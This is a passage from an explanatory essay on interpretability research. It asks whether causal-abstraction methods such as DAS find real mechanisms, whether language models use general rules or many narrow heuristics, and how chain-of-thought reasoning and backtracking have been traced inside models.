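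Wu and colleagues' most interesting argument is that the small network may have no single correct path. Since d and c are always equal, one can rotate the axes so that the diagonal carries the signal and c becomes a mixture of a disconnected direction and an unused one. They compare this to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two different ways. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in their small example, but reply that in a transformer the same rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream that bypasses them. This seems a good reason to treat GPT-2 differently, since the MLP layer and the bypass are separate parts of the network.

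### Comparing a part with the whole

Another check is to compare the effect of copying one direction with the effect of copying the whole state, which doesn't require deciding which directions are disconnected. In the small network, copying both d and m from the true run gives d = 1 and m = 0, and the output doesn't change. Copying only the part along the diagonal changes the output by +2, and copying only the part along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, changes it by −2. These two effects add up to 0, the effect of copying the whole state.

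Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, in general and to first order, the effects of copying each perpendicular part of a state separately add up to the effect of copying the whole state. This is exact for a linear network and approximate for others. Copying one part can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole state only if the rest of the state pushes the output in the opposite direction.

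Such excesses are common. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods of this kind, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one learned direction in the last state before the output moved the model's verdict on a film review about three times as far as patching the whole state did. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only that objective, so that it aimed for the effect that changing the input has. This removed most of the excess at that site across fourteen models, so a larger effect often reflects the training objective.

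By this standard, the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 is also slightly inflated, at 140.7% compared with 123.6%. The direction for true and false in Gemma-3-4B produced 67% of the full change, so it shows no such excess.

It also helps to ask whether the patched state could occur naturally. In the small network, (0, 1, −1) never does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes between harmless departures from the normal range and harmful ones, which can activate hidden pathways like m. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in pretrained models so that the pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt. On a task about gender, 81–100% of DAS's successes then ran mainly through the planted pathways. The experiment shows that a search will use such a pathway if one exists, but it doesn't measure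 how often ordinary training creates them.

### When any mapping is allowed

DAS normally looks for straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. One could apply any reversible function to a layer's activations, swap part of the result, and convert it back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with this freedom, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

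- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some activation at that layer leads to that answer.
- The steps of the algorithm can be assigned to layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The mapping can work like a lookup table. Each input produces a distinct activation, so the mapping can assign to that activation the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. After a swap, it can convert the new combination of values into an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. Such a mapping would carry out the whole algorithm itself, so for the dog/cat rule it could match the same network to both a comparison with 5 and a list of ten separate entries.

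In practice, Sutter and colleagues found close matches even without the last assumption. One of their tasks is to decide whether two pairs both contain equal items or both contain unequal items, the same pattern as the swapped dog/cat rule. Their most flexible mapping reached an IIA of more than 80% on a small network with random weights. On the task with two names, they got 100% on untrained Pythia language models. But IIA stayed near 50% for an algorithm that copies the first item and computes the answer from it, probably because the mapping had too little capacity.

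Restricting the mapping to rotations, as DAS does, makes the test informative again. On the task with pairs, IIA then fell sharply in the third layer, a drop that did not appear with the flexible mapping. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, IIA under linear mappings rose roughly as the model got better at the task, while an eight-layer nonlinear mapping matched the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training.

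Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify preferring linear mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which defends the framework, offers an empirical reason. Its authors knew of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do. A linear search can still find a curved representation if it allows enough dimensions. The curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku fits mostly within six dimensions, so swapping all six can move the model along the curve, while a search for one direction might miss its shape.

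An explanation that uses a linear mapping can also pass its tests and be wrong. Sutter and colleagues' mappings sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the mappings had partly learned the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear mappings imitate a proposed variable by linking unrelated features. One such mapping made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

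Another check is to test the explanation on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low, as it would be for a lookup table. Wu and colleagues also require DAS to be tested on new inputs, and they criticise an experiment by Makelov and colleagues that trained and tested a direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction could match a program that only returns the answer from the source run.

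### Many circuits for one behaviour

A small network can have thousands of explanations that pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations, each assigning a logic gate such as AND or OR to every neuron. They also used interchange interventions to test two algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm.

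As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one. Choosing the smallest circuit did not guarantee a single reading, since several could be equally small.

These numbers may exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four input cases, so it rules out few explanations. When the researchers trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates, and language models learn far more than four tasks. But language models are also much larger, which increases the number of explanations, and nobody can list all of their circuits to check which effect is larger.

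*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains a simpler case that shows where the ambiguity comes from. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the same yes-or-no input, and the output is "A or B". Either unit reproduces the behaviour perfectly when the other is deleted. We can't choose between these two explanations by preferring the simpler one, because they are identical except for which unit they use.

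A different intervention, setting A to 1 when the input is 0, rules out the circuit containing only B, because that circuit predicts 0 and the network outputs 1. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out the circuit containing only A. The remaining explanation, which includes both units, is correct. The right interventions were obvious in this example, but finding them in a large network is a research problem, because backup paths may become active only in certain contexts.

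Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. They note that Wu and colleagues used this view to defend DAS, since the directions it finds still predict and control behaviour. The defence is reasonable if the aim is to steer a model on familiar inputs, but less reassuring if it is to predict what the model will do on unfamiliar ones, where explanations that agreed on every test can give different predictions.

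### Findings in random networks

The dead salmon in the title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. The equivalent test for a neural network is to randomise its weights and repeat the analysis, since anything that still turns up cannot be the result of training.

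In one experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google, to predict whether a film review was positive. At every layer, the classifiers did far better than guessing, but their results were statistically indistinguishable from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only classifiers trained on the middle layers did better than those trained on the random copies.

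A classifier can read a property from a model's activations even if the model never computed it, because the input already contains much of the information. A review with the word "wonderful" produces different activations from one with "dreadful" even if the layers do nothing useful. A network with random weights will likewise represent the digits 3 and 8 differently, and a classifier could learn to separate the digits above 5 from the rest. Reading "greater than 5" from a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model has made the comparison.

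The researchers turn the control into a significance test. If B is the number of random networks and k is how many of them score at least as well as the trained one, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The test takes little compute but, as the researchers acknowledge, it is easy to pass. A trained network can pass by computing something that random networks don't, even if it never uses the result.

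### From one model to the next

An explanation may be correct only for the model and prompts that researchers studied. The bracket counter in sparse models seemed to detect nesting until the lists got long. GPT-2's greater-than circuit also ran on sentences where the correct year was an earlier one.

Whether a finding carries over to another model depends on what has to stay the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, separates five things that two models might share: what a component does, where it is, when in training it appears, how it connects to other components, and which region of weight space it occupies. In four sizes of Pythia model, each trained several times from different random starting weights, Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token. These heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training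 steps in all of the models, but their positions varied much more than their timing, especially between sizes.

These models are close relatives that learned from the same text, and attending to the previous token is about the simplest thing a head can do. If even these heads are in different places in different models, a claim about what a specific head in a specific layer does is unlikely to hold across models, but a claim about the order of steps might. The dog/cat results fit this pattern, because the condition came before the answer word in all three models but at different depths.

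### Checks on fitting and guiding

| Check | What it can rule out | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the whole state too | An effect that the search has inflated | Two real paths may cancel in the whole |
| Use only linear mappings | A mapping that does the algorithm's work | The mapping may link unrelated features |
| Test on new inputs and answer words | A memorised match | Another program may fit the new cases too |
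| Set single parts to other values | A backup path that passes for the only one | The tests may miss a path |
| Repeat on random networks | Information that was already in the input | The model may not use what it computes |
| Repeat on other models and prompts | A peculiarity of one model or prompt set | The same wrong explanation may fit them all |

Checks with new inputs, random networks and other models do little to show whether a rule guides a network or only fits its behavior, a distinction Quine drew. They show that a description fits widely and that training produced the fit. Restricting the mapping to linear functions helps a little more, because it keeps the mapping from doing the computation itself. But the learned direction in GPT-2's MLP layer was linear and came from a trained model, yet it worked mainly through a path that the model doesn't normally use.

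Evidence that a rule guides the network has to show which path the network takes when nobody intervenes. Comparing a part with the whole state bears on this directly, as does setting single parts to values that rival explanations treat differently, but neither is conclusive. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a program and a network can agree under every matching intervention, and this still doesn't establish where the network represents each of the program's variables. If two descriptions differ only by a rotation within one layer, as in the small network with d, m and c, there may be no further fact about which is correct.

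Thavarasa and Sukumar's evidence for a separate test in the dog/cat rule holds up fairly well. They copied the whole residual stream at the last position, so neither a search nor a flexible mapping could have inflated the effect. But their experiment doesn't show whether the copied state holds the truth of the condition or the number itself.

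## Do models apply one general rule or many narrow ones?

A model that gives the correct dog/cat answer for every digit may be comparing each digit with 5, or it may have stored ten separate facts, one per digit, or a few overlapping rules of thumb. Cognitive scientists debated the same question about people long before anyone could look inside a language model.

### The argument from systematicity

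In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that thoughts come in families. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Inferences come in families too. Nobody can infer P from "P and Q and R" and yet be unable to infer it from "P and Q". This property is called systematicity, and their argument from it runs roughly as follows:

- The ability to think one thought always comes with the ability to think its structural relatives.
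- Symbols explain this. The thought that John loves Mary has parts, the same parts can form the other thought, and mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged.
- In a network without such parts, nothing ties the two thoughts together. Someone could wire up a network that has one and lacks the other, so it would be a coincidence that people always have both.

They concluded that the brain may be a neural network that implements a symbol system, much as transistors implement a program, but that the mind is not a network at the level of thought. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma for network models of the mind. If a model can't explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory, and if it explains systematicity by implementing symbols, it is not an alternative to a symbolic theory.

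The third step is the weakest. Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that many researchers had already tried to represent structure in networks, so the disagreement could not be about whether networks have structure.

Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) proposes a rival account, in which a concept corresponds to the activity of many units, each standing for something finer than the concept. The connections between units act as soft constraints, which other constraints can outweigh. The network seems to follow a hard rule when almost all the constraints agree, but its behaviour departs from the rule when they don't, because the network never applies the rule itself. Fodor and Pylyshyn, who had already seen a version of this account, answered that dividing representations into finer parts does not help settle the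 question of architecture.

Suppose someone learns that if a glim is tarsk, it is also bovul, and that this glim is tarsk. If they conclude that it is bovul by applying a symbolic rule to the form "if A, then B", the invented words should make no difference, and any mistake needs another explanation, such as a lapse of memory. If they reach the conclusion through soft constraints, their accuracy should vary with the content and fall when familiar associations favor a different answer.

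Scores alone rarely decide between these predictions, because someone who thinks a model uses symbolic rules can blame its mistakes on memory, and someone who thinks it uses soft constraints can attribute its successes to constraints that happened to agree. Davies's condition for tacit knowledge, that cases with a common pattern have a common cause, is a better test because experimenters can check it inside a network.

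### Arithmetic with many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that four models of the time did arithmetic without a general procedure like the one children learn at school. The paper mainly studies Llama3-8B, which has a single token for every number up to 1,000 and so can answer "226 − 68 =" in one step. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and the MLP layers from the middle of the model onwards build up the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to get the answer right.

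Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One fires on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one input, such as whether the first number is even. None of them singles out 158, but together they can. Suppose one group of neurons raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another does so for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two groups both raise the scores of 158, 168 and 178, and of these only 158 leaves a remainder of 2.

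Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the most important neurons into such types, which they call heuristics, and then removed one type at a time. Removing a heuristic lowered accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other sums. Removing neurons from several of a sum's heuristics at once reduced accuracy much more. Removing 25 neurons per layer from Pythia-6.9B left it with almost no correct answers.

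The model's mistakes also fit this account. On average, more heuristics applied to the sums it got wrong than to the sums it got right, but their combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker. This is close to Smolensky's description of many small influences that usually add up to an exact answer but occasionally fail to.

A "narrow" rule can still cover many cases. A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 covers about 26,000 subtractions with numbers up to 1,000, far more than a memorised fact does. The researchers defined the neuron types by eye, and counted a neuron as a given type if its strongest responses overlapped enough with the expected pattern. A model that reads 226 as one token cannot easily use the school method of working digit by digit, so models that read digits separately might subtract differently.

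Later work has found that models reuse the same features across different contexts more than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59. One path estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit. The features for the last digit were also active in texts that contain no written sum, such as a citation where the model has to predict the year of a journal volume.

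*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, October 2026) compared circuits in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The circuit for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" resembled the one for calculating "two times one plus three", but differed from the one for spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" in words. Which circuit a model uses therefore seems to depend more on the operation than on the notation, which is a kind of generality.

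But accuracy did depend on the notation. Qwen3-8B got 90.8% of the sums right in numerals and 77.2% in words, while Qwen3-4B got 92.0% and 60.0%. The circuits are also made of attention heads and entire MLP layers, so we cannot tell from them whether the neurons inside follow a procedure or a set of heuristics. Kisako and colleagues mention heuristics as one possible reason the circuit for calculating did not fully carry over to a question about which operation comes first.

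### High scores without the rule

A set of narrow rules can also look like logical reasoning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT to decide whether a conclusion could be proved using only given facts and if-then rules, such as "if smart and cautious, sad". The proofs took up to six steps.

The researchers knew BERT could do this because they had set its weights by hand so that each layer carried out one step of reasoning, and that version solved every problem of up to ten steps. Training produced a different solution. The researchers generated problems in two ways, either choosing the rules at random and then working out what was true, or deciding what was true and then choosing rules to match. Both methods can produce every possible problem, but each produces some more often than others.

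| Problems in training | Problems in the test | No steps | Two steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Truth first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 57.3% |
| Truth first | Truth first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Truth first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 69.2% |

Each model did very well on problems from the generator used to train it and much worse on harder problems from the other. Training a model on both kinds didn't solve this. That model got 95.6% of new six-step problems right, but only 55.2% after a small change to one of the generators.

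One reason is that the number of rules partly predicts the answer. Adding a rule can make new conclusions provable but never makes old ones unprovable, so "yes" is more likely when there are more rules. Among the rules-first problems, the answer was "yes" for half of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. When Zhang and colleagues rebalanced the training problems to remove most of this clue, accuracy on six-step problems from the other generator rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. Many other clues remained, and removing just three of them together would have required generating at least 56 times as many problems.

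BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards, so these scores are weak evidence of what models can do now. Testing is still difficult, though, because a model that uses such clues and a model that applies the rules can both score close to 100% if the test problems come from the same generator as the training problems.

### Following a chain of variables

In other cases a general mechanism does develop, and Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, watched one form. They trained a transformer with 38 million parameters on 450,000 short programs, each with 16 assignments and a question. Here is a shortened example:

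k = 2, j = k, b = j, w = j, and what is w?

The answer is 2, and reaching it takes three steps: from w to j, from j to k, and from k to 2. The assignment to b is a distraction. Some programs needed four steps, and the letters and numbers changed between programs, so the model could not memorise that w means 2.

Accuracy rose in two jumps. For the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a number, and got about 12% right. It then reached 56%, largely by giving the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often works because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. Much later in training, accuracy jumped to over 99.9%, regardless of the answer's position or the chain's length.

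To see how the final model did this, the researchers changed the number at the start of the chain and patched activations from the changed program into the original. When the answer was not near the top, the number moved from one assignment to the next through the layers. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, so the model does not have a separate part for every step. The model also represented numbers and variable names in different sets of directions. Swapping only the number directions changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping the name directions did so 87%.

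This is the kind of common cause Davies asked for, but it is incomplete because the traced signal faded partway along four-step chains, even though the model still answered them correctly.

When the answer is on the first line, the fully trained model still uses the shortcut, sending that number straight to the end of the program in its earliest layers. The general mechanism overrides this only when the shortcut would be wrong. A model can therefore use a narrow rule on one input and a general one on the next, and its answers alone would not show which. Someone who ran patching experiments only on programs with the answer on line 1 would conclude that this model had learned little more than the shortcut.

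### Heads that track roles

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for something similar in Llama3-70B, a model trained on ordinary text. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a pattern and an unfinished third, such as "table green table", "river seven river" and "cloud stone". The pattern here is ABA, so the next word is "cloud". If the pattern were ABB, it would be "stone". The researchers chose the words at random so that the model could not rely on associations between them, and it got 95% right.

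They traced three groups of attention heads:

1. In the early layers, some heads look from the third word of each example to the earlier word that it repeats. They pass on mainly where that word stood, which marks the third word as an A or a B.
2. In the middle layers, other heads collect these marks at the end of the prompt and predict that an A comes next.
3. In later layers, another group finds the A of the unfinished example and copies the word, "cloud".

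The main experiment separated a word's role from the word itself. The last word is an A in "table green table" and a B in "green table table", so copying activations at that word from the second kind of prompt into the first changes its role but not the word. This moved the model's preference from "cloud" towards "stone", which should not happen if the heads carry only the word. Ablating the most important heads of any one group quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while a control test required removing almost every head to do the same.

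This result partly supports each side of the 1988 dispute. Yang and colleagues see it as support for the view that abstract reasoning needs symbols of some kind, though the network learned these symbols and did not have them built in. If they are right, the network implements a symbol system, which is the second horn of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. But the outputs of the first two groups still carry traces of the particular words. Smolensky would have expected these traces, which a strict symbol system would not keep.

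The task is also much simpler than conditional inference, because the model only has to detect which words are the same and continue the pattern. The patching covered just 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly. The result shows that a language model can process roles largely independently of the words that fill them, but not that the same heads process "if A, then B".

### Four cards

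People often fail to separate a rule from its content, and the best-known demonstration comes from the psychologist Peter Wason. In his selection task, participants see one side of four cards and have to say which ones they must turn over to find out whether a rule is true. A dog/cat version would have a number on one side of each card and a word on the other, with the rule "if the number is greater than 5, the word is 'dog'". The four cards show:

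8, 3, dog, cat

The right choice is 8 and "cat". The 8 breaks the rule if the other side has anything but "dog", and "cat" breaks it if the other side has a number greater than 5. The 3 and "dog" cannot break it. Choosing 8 corresponds to modus ponens and choosing "cat" to modus tollens. Most people choose 8 and leave out "cat", and many add "dog", which can only confirm the rule. In the usual version with letters and numbers, about one person in ten gets it right.

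Now suppose the rule is that anyone who drinks beer must be over a certain age, and the cards show "beer", "cola", an adult's age and a child's age. In a 1982 experiment by Richard Griggs and James Cox, about three-quarters of participants correctly chose the "beer" card and the card with the child's age. Psychologists call the difference in performance a content effect, because the form of the rule is the same. Part of it may come from the task, because looking for someone who breaks a law is not quite the same as checking whether a statement is true.

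Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) found content effects in language models too. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, they tested models and people on the selection task, syllogisms and simple inferences between sentences. Like people, the models did better when the content supported the logical answer.

Those models are now old, and newer ones handle unfamiliar content better, at least in simple arguments. For example, Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-8B reliably judged the four conditional forms even when Kean and Boix-Adsera wrote them with invented words. Familiar content can still mislead a model that must answer immediately. This happened when Bertolazzi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct valid syllogisms with false conclusions.

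A model could judge those four argument forms correctly for any words and still have no rule that covers a fifth. Qwen3-8B was one of the models that did so well with invented words, but it was much better at evaluating "A or not A" than "A and not A".

The standard selection task is now a poor test because it appears in many textbooks, usually with the solution, so a model may have learned which cards to pick without learning why. Changing the cards and the rule helps, but a model could still have learned the recipe "choose the card that matches the 'if' part and the one that contradicts the 'then' part". This recipe is fairly general, since it would solve any selection task of this form, but it would not enable a model to work out what follows from a conditional in the middle of an argument.

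### One mistake, several mechanisms

It is tempting to conclude that a model which makes human mistakes must reason as humans do. But quite different mechanisms would produce the same content effect:

- The model has learned a narrow rule for permissions and age limits, and has no general rule for conditionals.
- It has a general rule, but a separate signal for whether the conclusion is believable interferes with the answer.
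- It has one mechanism whose symbols carry traces of particular words, so that the words influence every step.
- It has learned from text by people who make these mistakes, and reproduces their answers.

Yang and colleagues suggest that impure symbols might explain content effects in language models, and perhaps in people. They did not test this, and the human data cannot settle it, because psychologists still disagree about what causes content effects in people.

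Interventions can separate some of these possibilities. Removing the interference from belief should restore the right answers if the model has a general judgement of validity, but not if it has none. When Bertolazzi and colleagues corrected for the overlap between truth and validity, Qwen3-14B became much more accurate, as one would expect if it already represented most of the valid forms as valid. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct made almost as many mistakes as before. Two models with similar content effects may therefore have them for different reasons.

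### What the tested range can hide

Correct answers are no easier to interpret than mistakes. Here is a set of narrow rules for the dog/cat task:

- If the number has one digit and it is 6, 7, 8 or 9, say "dog".
- If the number has two digits, say "dog".
- Otherwise, say "cat".

These rules give the right answer for every whole number from 0 to 99, so even a million tests in that range would not show that the network uses them instead of one general rule. Testing 100 would show it, because 100 has three digits and the rules wrongly give "cat". An intervention would also show it, because changing a threshold moves all the answers together, and no single change to a network with these narrow rules can do that.

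The same thing happens in trained networks. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) describes conditions that bring it about. Li and Webb trained small models from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns, giving them one complete example and a second to finish. In some training sets, any word could be an A or a B. In others, half the words were only ever an A and the other half only ever a B, so a model could succeed by learning each word's role. At test time, they swapped the roles of the two halves.

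Researchers also tested whether the models represent a word's role separately from the word itself. They averaged the activations at the third word over many ABA examples and, separately, over many ABB examples. Then they subtracted one average from the model's activations on a new prompt and added the other. If the model represents a role the same way across different words, this should change its answer to the one that fits the other pattern.

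That happened 98% of the time when every word could take either role, but almost never when every word had a fixed role, although those models still scored close to 100% on ordinary test prompts. Models trained on fixed roles also failed when the roles were swapped if their vocabulary had only 100 words, but they passed with larger vocabularies.

Variety had a similar effect in other respects:

| Training data | Answers that changed with the role |
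|---|---|
| 50 words, two patterns | 0% |
| 100 words, two patterns | 5% |
| 500 words or more, two patterns | close to 100% |
| 100 words, ten patterns | 95% |

Li and Webb took these measurements when each model first reached 95% accuracy. Models trained with 50 or 100 words also developed the common representation, but only after much longer training. They first learned a solution that worked on new prompts, then replaced or supplemented it with one that handled roles.

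In these experiments, the network's architecture mattered much less than the data, although Fodor and Pylyshyn expected a difference between kinds of architecture. A plain multilayer perceptron with no attention heads also reached 100%, but it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer.

Large language models learn from text that is far more varied than any of these training sets, which makes general mechanisms more likely for words and patterns that appear in many combinations. There is less reason to expect a general mechanism for a rule whose terms nearly always play the same roles, such as a rule about two drugs in which one is nearly always the treatment and the other the risk. Li and Webb caution that it is unclear how their results apply to large language models, whose training is longer as well as more varied. Their test is still easy to use on these models, because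 exchanging the two roles in a prompt requires no access to the weights.

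## How much do these accounts explain when a model reasons over many written steps?

Li and Webb's small models, like most models that researchers have traced, had to answer immediately. Current models usually work through a problem in text first, often for thousands of words, and training rewards these "reasoning models" for doing so. This text is called the model's chain of thought. The same weights produce every word of it, so a stored rule is available at every step, but the input keeps changing because it includes everything the model has written so far.

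### How far one pass can get

A transformer runs through its layers once per token, so a model with 48 layers performs 48 rounds of attention and MLP computation for each token, whether the problem is easy or hard.

A model with 48 layers could follow more than 48 steps on some problems. In a chain of variables such as k = 2, j = k, w = j, it could follow one link per layer, but it could also double its reach with each layer. Each line starts with one link ("w comes from j"). In one layer, the model can look up the line that each line points to and combine their links, so that each line reaches two links back. The next layer can combine these two-link results in the same way, so that each line reaches four links back. Ten layers would be enough for 1,024 links. Doubling works here because the model can join links in the middle of the chain before it knows the number at the start, which not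 every problem allows.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one pass of a transformer can be reproduced by a circuit of threshold gates, which are close relatives of McCulloch and Pitts's units, with a number of stages that doesn't grow with the input. The proof assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer, and that the number of bits in each activation grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Complexity theorists expect that such circuits can't solve every problem that an ordinary program solves in a reasonable time. If so, one pass of a transformer under these assumptions can't either. The result concerns inputs that keep growing, so we can't use it to work out how many steps a particular 48-layer model can manage on a particular page of text.

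Writing out intermediate steps gets around the limit. Each position can read vectors from earlier positions, but only those from lower layers, so a result from the last layer can return to the first only as a token. Each token gives the model another full run through its layers, though the last layer has to reduce its result to one choice from the vocabulary. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) cites Merrill and Sabharwal's result that a transformer with an idealised form of attention can solve every problem that a program can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), if the transformer can write a polynomial number of tokens.

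### Writing out a search

A model can also write down a guess and take it back later. Pan and colleagues used this to solve SAT problems, which ask whether any choice of true and false for a set of variables meets every condition on a list. In the version they studied, 3-SAT, each condition joins three items with "or". Many such conditions are if-then rules in disguise, since "not a, or not b, or c" rules out the same case as "if a and b, then c". Here is a short list:

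1. If a and b, then c.
2. If a and b, then not c.
3. a or b or c.

A search might first set a to true, then b. Rule 1 then requires c to be true, but rule 2 requires it to be false. The search therefore returns to its last assumption and sets b to false, so all three conditions hold whether c is true or false.

Pan and colleagues worked out weights that make a transformer with seven layers of five heads each write such a search, token by token. At each point, the network has to determine whether the current choices break a condition, whether a condition forces some value, or whether it must guess. This takes familiar threshold logic. If two of a condition's three items are false, the third has to be true, and if all three are false, there is a conflict.

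One pass checks all the conditions at once, so the longest possible text depends only on the number of variables, p. It is p·2^(p+1) tokens, but most of the formulas that Pan and colleagues tested needed no more than 8p·2^(0.08p):

| Variables | Worst case | Most formulas, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,480 tokens | 139 tokens |
| 20 | about 42 million tokens | 485 tokens |

This is a clear example of how small if-then mechanisms could add up to long reasoning. The weights contain a fixed set of rules for what to write next, and the text records the search's progress, including abandoned attempts. The network Pan and colleagues built solved random test problems perfectly, but each set of weights works only up to a certain number of variables. Softmax always gives a little attention to the wrong positions, and the resulting errors become too big on larger problems.

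Pan and colleagues also trained transformers on the text of such searches. These models did well on problems from a different generator if they had been trained on problems with the same number of variables, but did poorly otherwise. They were small models from 2024 trained on a single task, so this isn't evidence about what a current model can do with a SAT problem. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern with BERT, where weights for a general procedure existed but training led to different ones.

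### Which sentences change the answer

An ordinary chain of thought has no set definition of a step. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) treated each sentence as a step and measured how much it mattered. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 48-layer reasoning model, and ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Its solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

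The obvious way to measure how much a sentence affects the answer is to stop the model after that sentence and make it answer at once. By this measure, calculations matter most, but it can miss the sentence that led to the calculation. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, and the model starts with that answer. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. If the model wrote that it should check 20 another way and then had to answer immediately, it would still say 20, and the decision to check would seem to have had no effect.

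Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times without it. They compared the final answers, ignoring cases where the model wrote something similar after the sentence was removed. Plans and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, now affected the answers more than calculations or recalled facts did.

This identifies places in the text but not a mechanism. To look for one, the researchers examined "receiver heads", which are attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences. Removing these heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. The heads also attended most to sentences that express plans, doubts or checks. But the attention a sentence received from them was only weakly correlated with its effect on later sentences (0.22). The heads may carry some of the influence of a plan, but we still don't know how a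 model forms a plan or turns one into the next calculation.

### What comes before "Wait"

Backtracking looks like following the rule "if the current approach seems wrong, try another." Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the internal signal that triggers it in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made by further training Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted the average over the whole text. Adding the resulting direction to the residual stream at layer 10 made the model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often.

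They then calculated the direction from the original Llama model's activations on the same texts. The two directions were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74, and the one from the original model worked about as well in the reasoning model. Neither direction made the original model backtrack. The signal therefore seems to have existed before the reasoning training, which taught later layers to respond to it in a new way. In the terms used for the dog/cat rule, the training may have added the routing to a test that was already partly there. Ward and colleagues suggest more cautiously that the direction may represent some more abstract concept that the two models use differently.

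Ward and colleagues' study comes closest in this section to finding a mechanism, because changing an internal state changes the behaviour, and the direction doesn't simply raise the score of the word "wait". But the direction is only one component. It is present in much of the text where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Random noise also produces some extra "Wait"s. Ward and colleagues suspect that several such signals combine, which would resemble the overlapping heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in arithmetic. They studied only one reasoning model, and they don't know what the model detects when it appears to notice a mistake.

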